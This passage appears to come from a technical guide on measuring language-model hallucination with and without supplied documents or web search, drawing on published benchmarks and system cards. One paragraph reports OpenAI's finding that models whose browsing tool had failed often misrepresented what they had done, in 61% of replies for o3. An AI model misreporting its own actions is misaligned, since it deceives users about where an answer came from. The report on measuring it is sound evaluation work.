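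$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{101}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{101} \approx 2 \times 10^{-19}$$

Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) uses the same test to compare models on 1,273 questions. It also gives a confidence interval for each difference, which is usually more informative than the probability. If $g$ answers out of $n$ are gained and $l$ are lost, an approximate 95% interval for the gain is

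$$\frac{g-l}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{g+l-\frac{(g-l)^2}{n}}$$

This gives 42.5 points, plus or minus 7.9. Treating the two conditions as separate samples would have given a margin of 8.8, so pairing narrows it only slightly here. Pairing helps more when few answers change, such as when a team compares two similar retrievers. As in a closed-book test, a team with many questions from each manual should resample whole manuals instead.

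Someone should also read the eight lost answers one by one, because the system did worse than the model alone on those questions, and that doesn't show up in an average.

### A paired test on financial regulations

Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, ran such a comparison on questions about financial regulation, mostly Mexican. Of the 191 questions they evaluated, their retriever found no text for 56 and insufficient text for 35. They set two more aside as defective, which left 98 with sufficient passages.

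Ten models answered 95 to 98 of those questions correctly with the passages, but only 16 to 36 without them. Kimi-K3 went from 36 to 98, and gpt-oss-120b from 16 to 95. McNemar's test gave a p-value below 0.001 for every model. No model got a question wrong with the passages that it had answered correctly without them. This is limited evidence, because the models made only six mistakes in total with the passages, and such a case could only have appeared among those six.

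The two conditions also used different prompts. The models had to answer every question when given passages, but could abstain without them. Hu and colleagues tested the effect of this difference on the 56 questions for which the retriever had found nothing. Requiring an answer raised accuracy by 12.5 points for one model and 10.7 for another, and made no significant difference for the other eight. These effects are far too small to explain gains of 63 to 81 points.

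The choice of questions is a bigger limitation. Hu and colleagues selected the 98 questions after seeing earlier results. Language models judged which passages were sufficient, with access to some of the tested models' answers, and also graded the answers. No independent expert checked this work. All 98 questions had a sufficient passage, so the result estimates the gap with perfect documents and excludes errors caused by poor retrieval. Qwen3.6-27B got all 98 right when given sufficient passages, but only 141 of the full 191 (74%) when given whatever the retriever had found.

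The size of the gap also depends on the model. More capable Claude models, which Hu and colleagues ran through a separate agent system, answered 54 to 65 of the 98 questions from memory. They still did much better with the passages, but had less room to improve.

### When the model already knows the answer

Hu and colleagues also found nine questions that at least one model answered correctly even though the retrieved text didn't contain the answer. The models had answered from memory, but an ordinary document test would have counted these answers as coming from the documents.

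This leakage doesn't inflate the gap in a paired test. If the model knows an answer and gives it in both conditions, the question adds one right answer to each score and leaves the gap unchanged. Leakage does inflate the document score, which matters if the system will work with private or new documents that the model cannot know.

The maintenance team can correct for this by looking only at the 130 questions that the model did not answer correctly from memory. With its own retrieval, the system answered 93 of them (72%) correctly, compared with 77.5% of the full set. With the right page, it must have answered at least 114 of them (88%) correctly, since at most 70 of its 184 correct answers were to questions it could already answer from memory. These figures may be slightly too low, because questions that are hard to answer from memory can also be harder to answer from a page.

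A team that only has a document test can still add a no-document baseline. For the collection of 800 PDFs, *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* asked six models to guess the answers from the questions alone. The prompt told them always to answer and to choose at random on yes-or-no questions. The models got between 9.1% and 15.2% right, with an average of 11.2%. About 3 points of that average came from luck on questions with two possible answers, and the other 8 or so from recall. GPT-5, for instance, correctly named the US special inspector general for Afghanistan in 2014.

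Well-known test sets can leak much more. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed the documents from several public tests and found that GPT-4o still gave the exact reference answer to 41% of the questions in HotpotQA, a popular older set. It did so for 27% of the questions in MuSiQue, a newer set whose questions are more closely tied to their documents.

A baseline for leakage should make the model guess, because it may abstain on questions it could have answered correctly. Forced guessing is a poor test of what users would experience without documents, so a team that wants to measure both needs two closed-book runs, one that requires an answer and one that allows abstention.

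Even a good baseline cannot show which answers came from memory when the model also had the documents. *RePCS* (2025) describes a method that runs each question with and without retrieval and checks how much the model's output changes. A small change may mean that the model did not use the documents, or that it used them and they supported the answer it would have given from memory.

Altering the documents separates these two cases, as in Abbas and colleagues' experiment with false dates. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) is a collection of altered passages that stores the original and altered answers to each question, which makes replies easy to grade.

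One altered copy of a document may not be enough, because the model can answer correctly or incorrectly by luck. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *PRGB Benchmark*, replace the key value in a document with a placeholder, fill it with three different values in turn, and ask the question each time. Qwen2.5 models of several sizes answered about 30% of the questions correctly with some values and incorrectly with others.

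A lower score on altered documents can have causes other than leakage. For each question, Fang and colleagues chose the rewritten passage that most strongly contradicted what the model knew. Scores fell by as much as 30% (for DeepSeek-V3 on HotpotQA), but they fell less when the replacements were random. At least part of the drop therefore probably came from the models' difficulty in accepting very surprising documents.

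Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *MemoReason* when they replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles with fictitious ones. All nine models they tested did worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, by up to 15.7 points on one type of question. Yet when a model failed on the fictitious version, it rarely gave the real-world answer. Unfamiliar content seems to make a text harder to reason about, even when the model isn't reciting what it remembers. If so, a private manual full of obscure part names may cause the same difficulty, and the score on altered documents could better predict how well a model will handle it.

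Altered documents also have to remain consistent. Tighidet and colleagues wrote rules to make totals add up, keep dates in order and keep numbers plausible. The work took about 200 hours, and people had to correct almost half of the questions and answers a language model had drafted. Changing a pump manual is easier, but a tester who raises the casing-bolt limit from 59 to 62 pound-feet must also change 80 newton-metres to 84 in the same row and correct any other page that repeats the limit. Otherwise the manual will contradict itself, and a model would be right not to answer.

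## Results in medicine, law, software and engineering

A maintenance team can give a model the right manual, but published tests of leading models more often measure the practical gap between answers with and without web search.

### GPT-5 with and without browsing

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes this kind of test for long answers. The prompts came from two public collections. LongFact has questions about broad concepts and about particular things, such as people or places, and FActScore has requests for biographies of notable people. OpenAI used o3, an older reasoning model, to grade the answers:

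1. o3 listed every factual claim in the answer that was relevant to the prompt.
2. OpenAI grouped the claims into batches of ten.
3. Another copy of o3 used web browsing to check each claim, and marked it true, false or unsure.

The score is the percentage of claims that were wrong. These are the results for o3 itself and for gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. They come from two charts in the card, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*:

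| Prompts | gpt-5-thinking, browsing off | gpt-5-thinking, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, particular things | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

This matching of the charts' bars to the models is consistent with OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 in both settings.

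Browsing reduced errors in all six comparisons, by about three-quarters on biographies but by only 24% to 43% on the LongFact questions. We would expect this difference because models recall rare facts less reliably. A biography is full of dates, places and job titles that appear in few texts, whereas thousands of texts may explain a broad concept.

The choice of model mattered more than browsing. On all three sets of prompts, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors from memory than o3 made with web access. Documents usually help a given model, but a weaker model with documents can still be less reliable than a stronger one without them.

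If errors are independent, the drop in the error rate per claim from 3.7% to 1.0% would cut the chance of at least one error in a 20-claim biography from 53% to 18%.

The smallest differences in the table may be unreliable, because o3 graded every answer, including its own. In a related test on ChatGPT conversations, human reviewers agreed with OpenAI's automatic grader on 75% of claims. When they disagreed, OpenAI found that the grader tended to catch errors the humans had missed. Even so, a grader that wrongly rejects one true claim in 200 produces an apparent error rate of 0.5% from its own mistakes alone. The drop from 3.7% to 1.0% is therefore more convincing than the drop from 1.1% to 0.7%.

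In a long answer, a model can also leave out whatever it is unsure of. SimpleQA asks short factual questions, so a model must either answer or decline. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% wrongly, so it must have declined about 5%. OpenAI calls the 40% a hallucination rate, but the AA-Omniscience formula, which divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly, would give 89%.

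Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) cite an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for the same model with web search in *HalluHard*. That is a gain of about 40 points, although the two figures come from different runs. The score can hardly go higher, since an estimated 3% of the test's questions or answers are faulty. The same model can therefore gain less than a point from browsing on one test and 40 points on another, depending on whether it can choose which facts to mention.

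A search engine can also lead a model to a published answer key. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes precautions against this in a test on laboratory protocols. OpenAI blocked a list of websites, used a program to flag signs of cheating, and reviewed every flagged case by hand. A company testing its own system has a simpler job, but it should still check that its answer sheet isn't in the archive the system searches.

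### What OpenAI has measured since

In December 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, rather than on LongFact or FActScore. It measured the share of claims with a factual error and the share of answers with at least one major error. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, including legal and regulatory questions and financial and tax questions.

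The Mashable article *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025) reports an average hallucination rate of 10.9% for GPT-5.2, which web access cut by almost half, to 5.8%. The article does not specify whether these are percentages of claims or of whole answers. The two can differ widely, as the 20-claim example shows, so the 5.8% cannot be compared with the 1.0% for GPT-5.

Two later system cards don't help with the comparison either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no hallucination test among its baseline safety evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged error significantly less often. The test is a sensible way to track progress on hard cases, but OpenAI describes no run with browsing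 off.

Browsing can also fail, and the model should then say so. OpenAI gave models questions that required browsing while the browsing tool was broken, and measured how often their replies misrepresented what they had done. The rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on similar tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, so it may do worse when a tool breaks in an unfamiliar way. For the mechanic, a reply that hid the failure would be worse than an ordinary answer from memory, because it would appear to come from the manual.

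### How HalluHard works

Fan and colleagues tested models in four specialist fields, and ran two of them both with and without web search. Their benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on coding. Another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so the tested model gives three answers in total. In every field except coding, the model must cite sources for its factual claims, and the researchers check those citations.

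To limit the cost, they used 100 of the opening questions in each of these three fields and sampled five claims from each answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per model and field. Their automatic judge, based on GPT-5-mini, searches for the cited source in up to five rounds and can read full web pages and PDF files. It then decides two things:

1. Does the cited source exist, and are its details correct?
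2. Does the source support the claim?

A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but described the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper stresses that the right answers should not change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper existed would have missed the error.

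Coding answers rarely have citations, so the judge checks the whole answer for invented packages, imports and functions. An answer fails if it contains even one. Each model gave 600 coding answers.

These are the hallucination rates for the two models, with and without search:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, memory | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, memory | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
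| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |

Search helped greatly in medicine and research, and unevenly in law and coding. With search, the rate rose by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 in law and by 3.3 points for Opus 4.5 in coding. Rough 95% margins for these differences are 3.4 and 5 points, so both rises could be due to chance. Fan and colleagues also average the four fields, which gives Opus 4.5 a rate of 60.0% without search and 30.2% with it. That average is hard to interpret because the coding figure is a share of answers and the other three are shares of claims.

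HalluHard counts a true claim with a wrong citation as a hallucination, so the 85.6% does not mean that most of Opus 4.5's medical claims were false. The benchmark measures whether a reader could check the answer against its stated sources, which is reasonable to want from a medical or legal assistant. But this gives models with search an advantage, because a model without search has to produce its citations from memory too.

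The hallucination rate measured for GPT-5.2 Thinking on legal questions varies widely with the test method. With browsing on, the model had a rate below 1% on legal and regulatory questions in OpenAI's test and 35.6% on legal cases in Fan and colleagues' test. OpenAI looked for factual errors in answers to typical users' questions. Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions, continued each conversation for three answers, and checked every sampled claim against its citation. For a law firm, the more relevant rate is the one from the test closer to its own work.

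### Law

The legal questions came mainly from an earlier study by Magesh and colleagues. They include bar-exam questions, questions about legal rules and questions about changes in the law. One asks whether a court should admit a witness's account of what a defendant said the night before an alleged assault.

Both models did much better from memory in law than in medicine, possibly because many texts discuss the same well-known cases and rules of evidence. Bar-exam questions also depend on applying a rule to new facts, and a search engine is less useful for that than for finding a dosage. Both explanations are guesses, because the results combine all types of legal question.

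For GPT-5.2, more reasoning helped more than search did. Fan and colleagues varied how much each model reasoned before answering legal questions from memory:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2, memory | Claude Opus 4.5, memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | Not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

GPT-5.2 had a lower rate from memory at high effort than with search at default effort (35.6%). Opus 4.5's rate barely changed with effort but fell by almost 12 points with search. A firm choosing between high effort and search would therefore have reached opposite conclusions depending on which model it tried. It would also need to test the two together, since the combination may work better than either alone.

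GPT-5.2 did worse at medium reasoning effort than at low. Fan and colleagues point out that models write longer answers when they reason more, which creates more opportunities for error. The number of different references in GPT-5.2's answers rose from 647 with no reasoning to 920 at high effort.

In the fields that required citations, hallucination rates also rose later in a conversation. Depending on the model and field, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again later. The context window includes the model's earlier replies, so the model can treat a case it invented as if it came from a supplied document. A lawyer who finds a false citation should remove it or start a new conversation before asking another question.

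### Medicine and research papers

Fan and colleagues based the medical questions on guidelines from bodies such as NICE, which advises the health service in England. They chose guidelines that were public before 2023 and used GPT-5-mini to write open questions in the style of a written exam. One question requires the model to explain how protein kinase inhibitors work against cancer and give examples of their targets.

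Without search, the tested models' hallucination rates on these questions ranged from 72.7% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning to 95.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Given the guidelines' age, the models may well have seen many of them in training, so search would probably help even more with guidelines that have changed recently.

For research papers, Fan and colleagues report wrong references and unsupported claims separately. Combining these figures with the overall rates shows what happened to all the claims:

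| Outcome | Claude Opus 4.5, memory | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, memory | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented reference | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Correct reference that doesn't support the claim | 45.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Correct reference that supports the claim | 16.0% | 70.4% | 24.7% | 47.4% |

Search removed most of the invented references for both models. It also halved the share of Opus 4.5's claims that cited a real source that did not support them. That share hardly changed for GPT-5.2, and was still almost half of its claims with search. A user who clicked one of these links and saw the right title could easily assume that the paper supported the claim.

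This is probably because neither model could open PDF files from the links it found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic sources, which are ordinary web pages. Opus 4.5's advantage may therefore come partly from using sources it could read. An encyclopedia article that supports a claim may still be a poor citation for a doctor who needs the evidence behind a treatment.

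A retrieval system with its own archive can avoid this problem by converting every PDF to text in advance. Its operator should check that the text includes the tables and footnotes, since a model given only a title and summary may fill in the rest from memory.

The judge is accurate enough to detect differences this large. Two postgraduate students marked more than 120 claims about research papers, and the judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the decisions about support. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. Such errors could shift a rate by several points but hardly explain Opus 4.5's fall from 84.0% to 29.6%.

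A bigger reason for caution is that both models date from late 2025. Hallucination rates on HalluHard were already falling quickly with each release. In medicine, the rate from memory fell from 83.8% for GPT-5-thinking to 74.0% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, released a few months later. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, OpenAI reports a score of 45.9 for GPT-5.2 and 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That test does not separate memory from search, so it is unclear whether newer models have a smaller gap between the two or are better in both conditions.

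### Software

In coding, a model can invent an exact name at several points. Fan and colleagues looked for three kinds of invention in Python, Scala, R and Elixir:

- **Installation:** a command to install a package or version that does not exist, such as version 9.4.1 of "pandas-pro".
- **Import:** code that loads a package that does not exist, or a part that a real package lacks.
- **Function call:** a call to a function that a real package lacks, or a made-up setting for one that it has.

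Invented function calls were the most common. One example is `pandas.read_jsonl`, which looks right because pandas, a popular Python package for handling data, has a function called `read_json`. Fan and colleagues suggest that websites often repeat function names, while details of how the functions behave usually appear only in full source texts.

Search halved GPT-5.2's rate in coding but did not help Opus 4.5, which had the lower rate from memory. A model that is allowed to search may not look up the documentation for a function, in which case search access does not help it. A fairer test of whether documentation helps would put the relevant page, for the right version, in the prompt.

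Some of the questions also encourage models to make things up. One asks for examples of five Scala libraries that implement a gossip protocol, a way for computers in a cluster to share information. If a model knows of only three, it has to ignore part of the request to stay accurate. HalluHard's hallucination rates for coding may therefore be higher than those for ordinary programming, where people more often want one working solution.

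Unlike in law and medicine, hallucination rates in coding fell as the conversation went on. The first request was usually broad, such as building a whole program, while later ones dealt with a single function or error, which gave the model fewer chances to make things up.

Programmers can also catch many of these errors by running the code. A call to a missing function fails immediately, whereas a wrong torque value gives no warning until something breaks. Invented package names are more dangerous, because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models often make up. HalluHard does not measure whether the code works, so an answer can pass even if it calls a real function that does the wrong thing.

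### Whether the field itself matters

The differences between fields may depend more on how rare the facts are than on whether the subject is law or medicine. Fan and colleagues checked this with 350 short questions on art, geography, history, research and science. For art and research, they used the same question templates for invented items and for real but obscure ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations.

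They found no clear differences between the subjects. Models were more likely to decline questions about invented items than about obscure real ones, which they more often answered wrongly. This fits the finding that a faintly familiar name could suppress Claude 3.5 Haiku's tendency to decline. A test made up of invented products would therefore overstate how well a model handles obscure real ones.

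A hospital therefore can't rely on 85.6%, or any other figure for "medicine", to estimate accuracy on its own questions. Accuracy may differ more between a question about a common drug and one about a rare interaction than between the average medical question and the average legal one.

### Web addresses from memory

Exact web addresses are another kind of identifier that models have to recall character by character. *Octen-WebGR* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six current models on 5,000 searches from September 2026 in which people were clearly looking for one particular page. Someone who types "nyt connections", for example, usually wants the page with the *New York Times* puzzle of that name. Each model was told to use no tools and list the ten most likely addresses for each search.

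An answer was correct if the first address was the page that most people had clicked. The table also shows how often the first address was at least on the right site:

| System | Right page first | Right site first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.8% | 52.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.8% | 44.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 29.1% | 43.0% |
| Table of past clicks | 58.9% | 60.7% |
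| Octen-WebGR-4B | 59.8% | 67.6% |

Even the best models named the right page little more than a third of the time. They often named the wrong page on the right site, much as earlier models might name the wrong city as a birthplace. The sample favours popular pages, because searches with more clicks were more likely to be included. GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 8.4% on searches that did not appear in Octen's training data.

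Many of the web addresses may not have existed. Depending on the model, only 38% to 61% appeared in a collection of 349 million addresses that people had clicked. The others could include real pages that nobody in the data had visited, so these figures don't show how many were invented.

Xu and colleagues did not give the six models a search engine, so the test does not measure how much one would help. They built the rival system, Octen-WebGR-4B, and trained it for this task. Each model handled 250 searches in one session, which may have lowered its score. The researchers kept no tool logs for the GPT-6 models, so they cannot confirm that those models followed the instruction not to search. If any of those models did search, their scores from memory alone would be even lower than the reported ones.

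The last two rows of the table give a rare direct comparison between looking something up and storing it in a model's weights. The table of past clicks simply returns the page that people chose before. Octen-WebGR-4B is a small language model trained on the same kind of data, and it can only return addresses from a fixed list of real ones. Across all September searches for a single page, their results depended on what had happened before:

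| Type of search | Table of past clicks | Octen-WebGR-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Same search, same page as in the training data | 93.4% | 88.2% |
| New wording for a page with many past searches | 0% | 30.9% |
| Same search, but people now want a different page | 0% | 9.5% |

The lookup table did better when it had the right entry. The model failed to recall some entries but could handle new wording, which an exact lookup cannot do. Neither did well when the answer had changed, and the table did worse because it kept returning the old page.

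Repetition in training mattered here too. In one of the shorter training runs, a model of the same size put the right page first for 37.2% of the search-page pairs it had seen once and 68.7% of those it had seen twice. Pairs that appeared twice may also have been easier, but the difference is large and is consistent with the *NanoKnow* results on repeated facts.

In a question-answering system, the software should attach links and part numbers from its own records. If the model must write an identifier, the software can check it against a list of valid ones. This will catch links and part numbers that do not exist, but not real ones that belong to something else.

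### Engineering and the gaps in the evidence

Neither OpenAI's tests nor HalluHard has a category for mechanical engineering or chemistry, so the likely gap between answering from memory and from supplied documents on a question about bolt torque has to be estimated from related evidence. The test closest in form is Hu and colleagues' test on financial regulations, in which supplied passages greatly raised accuracy. Models also invent function calls and web addresses, which suggests that they are poor at recalling exact identifiers, even for things whose names they know.

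The financial test does not capture a failure that could occur in engineering when a model has web search. The model might find the Goulds manual, fail to open the PDF, and give a torque value from memory with a link to the manual. The same failure affected almost half of GPT-5.2's claims about research papers. A maintenance team can check for it by adding web search as a condition in its own paired test.

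The table below summarizes the results. The medical, legal and coding comparisons all use models from late 2025, so none measures the gap between answering from memory and from supplied documents for a leading model released in 2026. The web-address test uses recent models, but they answer only from memory.

| Field | From memory | With documents or search | Models from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
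| Biographies | 3.7% of claims wrong | 1.0% | August 2025 | An older model graded the answers, and the score ignores omissions |
| Medicine | 74.0–85.6% of claims without valid support | 29.2–48.8% | Late 2025 | A true claim with a bad citation counts as a hallucination |
| Research papers | 75.3–84.0% of claims without valid support | 29.6–52.6% | Late 2025 | The models could not open PDF files they found |
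| Law | 33.5–44.8% of claims without valid support | 33.0–35.6% | Late 2025 | Results combine recall questions with reasoning questions |
| Software | 25.7–32.2% of answers with an invention | 15.8–29.0% | Late 2025 | No check that the code works |
| Financial regulation | 16–36 of 98 right | 95–98 of 98 | 2025–2026 | Researchers chose the questions after seeing earlier results |
| Web addresses | At most 37.5% right | Not measured | 2026 | Popular pages dominate the sample |
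| Mechanical engineering, chemistry | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | None | Estimates depend on results from other fields |

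## Why answers fail even when documents are supplied

A system with a pump manual can still give the wrong torque value because its search missed the table, because the model never opened the page, or because it read the wrong row. The wrong number looks the same to the mechanic in every case, but each cause needs a different fix. An operator can tell the causes apart with a log of each search, the passages it returned and the editions they came from, any pages the model opened, the full prompt and the reply. It makes sense to read the log in that order because the model can't read a table that the search never found.

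### The search misses the right passage

If the search fails, none of the passages in the log contains the answer. Someone should then look for the answer in the collection by hand. The retriever needs work if the answer is there, and otherwise the collection needs documents that contain it.

Even well-known test sets often supply too little text to answer their questions. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model judge whether the passages supplied with each question were enough. They were enough for only about 44% of HotpotQA questions and 45% of MuSiQue questions, compared with 77% for FreshQA, a set about changing facts that used web pages chosen by people.

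A single search is especially likely to fail when a question takes two steps. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) gives the example of a request for the specifications of a project's server. The project documents contain only the server's ID, and the specifications are in another database. The cross-reference between the pump manual's two bolt tables creates the same problem.

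Their system, a Google product, adds a check before the final answer:

1. A model reads the question, the retrieved passages and a draft answer.
2. It lists whatever the passages don't cover, such as a patient's allergic reactions when a doctor has asked about medication, diet and allergies.
3. Another model writes a new search for the missing information, for example for "rashes".
4. The first model checks again, and the system answers once the passages cover the whole question.

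Google tested this on 824 questions about 2,676 PDF files, with three unrelated collections added as distractions. A language model graded 90.1% of the answers as correct. Google was testing its own product, and the figure doesn't show how many of the other replies were wrong and how many were abstentions. The difference matters because, in *DeclineCraft*, models that could request more searches became worse at declining to answer when they should.

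Known cross-references have an easier fix. When the software splits the manual into passages, it can store the general bolt table together with the table it refers to.

### The passage is relevant but insufficient

A passage can be about the right subject and still lack the answer. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) use the example of a question asking which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A sufficient passage would name CERN, so a passage on the usual causes of 404 errors is closely related but doesn't help. In a log, this failure appears as a reply with a specific value that is in none of the passages.

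Joren and colleagues call a passage sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. Software can judge this without knowing the right answer, so the check can run while a user waits. Under this definition, a passage with a wrong torque value still counts as sufficient. Experts labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched theirs on 93%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Checking whether the passage contained the reference answer matched the experts' labels 81% of the time.

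Here is what four models did with those 115 questions, 63 of which had sufficient passages:

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
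| Gemma 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

When the passages lacked enough information to answer the question, the models declined at least half the time but still gave many wrong answers. A single reply changes a model's result by about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. These models are from 2024, but in the RefusalBench tests, later models also often answered when information was missing.

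Models declined to answer less often when they were given documents. On one set of questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% without documents to 18.6% with them. The rate of wrong answers is a better measure, because abstentions also fall when documents help a model answer correctly. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the second figure covers only questions for which the retrieved documents were insufficient, and those questions may be harder.

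Making the system decline whenever the passages are insufficient would prevent some errors, but it would also lose many right answers. On the public test sets, leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient passages. They guessed at yes-or-no questions, recalled the answer, or filled in a missing step from memory. A maintenance team may be willing to lose such answers, because a mechanic cannot check them against the manual.

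For less strict uses, Joren and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from two signals: whether the passages were sufficient and how confident the language model was in its answer. The system declined to answer when the predicted risk was too high. For the same share of questions answered, this improved accuracy by up to about 10 points compared with using confidence alone, though it made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue.

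Training a model to decline worked badly. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples. In 400 of these, the passages were insufficient to answer the question, and the researchers had changed the answer to "I don't know". On MuSiQue, the fine-tuned model abstained less often than before (2.2% of the time, down from 11.8%) and answered wrongly more often (74.8%, up from 59.4%). The training was unstable, so a more careful attempt might do better.

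### Irrelevant passages distract the model

A retriever that finds the right table usually returns other text with it. If the model wrongly answers 53 pound-feet, the log may contain both the right table and the row for the neighbouring 3198, where the model got its number. Repantis and colleagues found that replacing the most confusing passages with less confusing ones improved accuracy. Irrelevant text also lowered the accuracy of the small *NanoKnow* models.

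Ordinary search results seem to do less harm than text written to mislead. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, gave 11 models 1,500 questions with 5 to 100 Wikipedia passages. Each model did at least as well with retrieval as without it more than 80% of the time, and GPT-4o and o3-mini did so more than 90% of the time.

This measure is more lenient than it looks, because it counts a question as a success even when the model gets it wrong both from memory and with documents. In the maintenance team's invented results, retrieval turned 8 of 200 answers from right to wrong, which would give a score of 96%. But the model had answered only 70 questions correctly from memory, so retrieval spoiled 11% of its correct answers. Some larger models scored lower than smaller ones because they answer more questions correctly from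 memory, which leaves more correct answers for retrieval to spoil.

Cao and colleagues reduced these losses by having the model answer from memory first and adding that draft to the prompt, but this also limited how much the model could gain from retrieval. In a technical archive, it is probably better to remove distracting material before it reaches the model, for instance by restricting the search to documents about the 3196.

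### The passage is available but the model does not read it

Whether a model uses a passage in a long prompt can depend on the passage's position. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that when models failed to locate the relevant text, their reasoning suffered most if that text was in the middle. Roig (2026) tested 33 models and found that the amount of text they could use was often far below the advertised maximum. A team can check for both problems by placing the same passage at the start, middle and end of a prompt of realistic length.

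When a model searches the web, the page with the answer may never reach its prompt. A search tool typically returns a list of titles and short extracts, called snippets, and the model decides whether to open anything. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026. Luna searched once, got 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing PayPal's own website. The answer was wrong, because Enrique Lores had taken over as CEO on 1 March.

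Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff any of the models' developers had reported. Of these, 62 came from drug labels, and the rest were about company finances (52), athletes changing clubs (47), deaths (43), changes of senior company officers (13), and whether chemicals cause cancer (8). They tested Luna with its normal web search. Then, for each question, they gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same ten search results, which always included a page with the right answer that the models could open.

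Search improved every model's accuracy in judging whether claims such as "Bernardo Silva plays for Real Madrid CF" were true or false, by 27 to 42 percentage points. Without search, the models scored between 46% and 58%, close to guessing, as one would expect for facts newer than their training.

How much the models read varied enormously. With the fixed results, gpt-oss-120b answered without opening a page in 2.6% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 76.0%. Luna did so in 9.9% of cases with the fixed results but 53.6% with its normal search. Answers from snippets alone were more often out of date, and more often cited a page that contradicted them:

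| What the model did | Out-of-date answers | Answers contradicted by their citation |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Cited a page it had opened | 1.3% | 2.3% |

These rates alone don't prove that reading the page prevents errors, because weaker models may both open fewer pages and make more mistakes. Another experiment gives stronger evidence. Walters and colleagues took 50 false claims that an athlete still played for a former club, and counted how often three models accepted them under different conditions:

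| What the model had | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results, with pages it could open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
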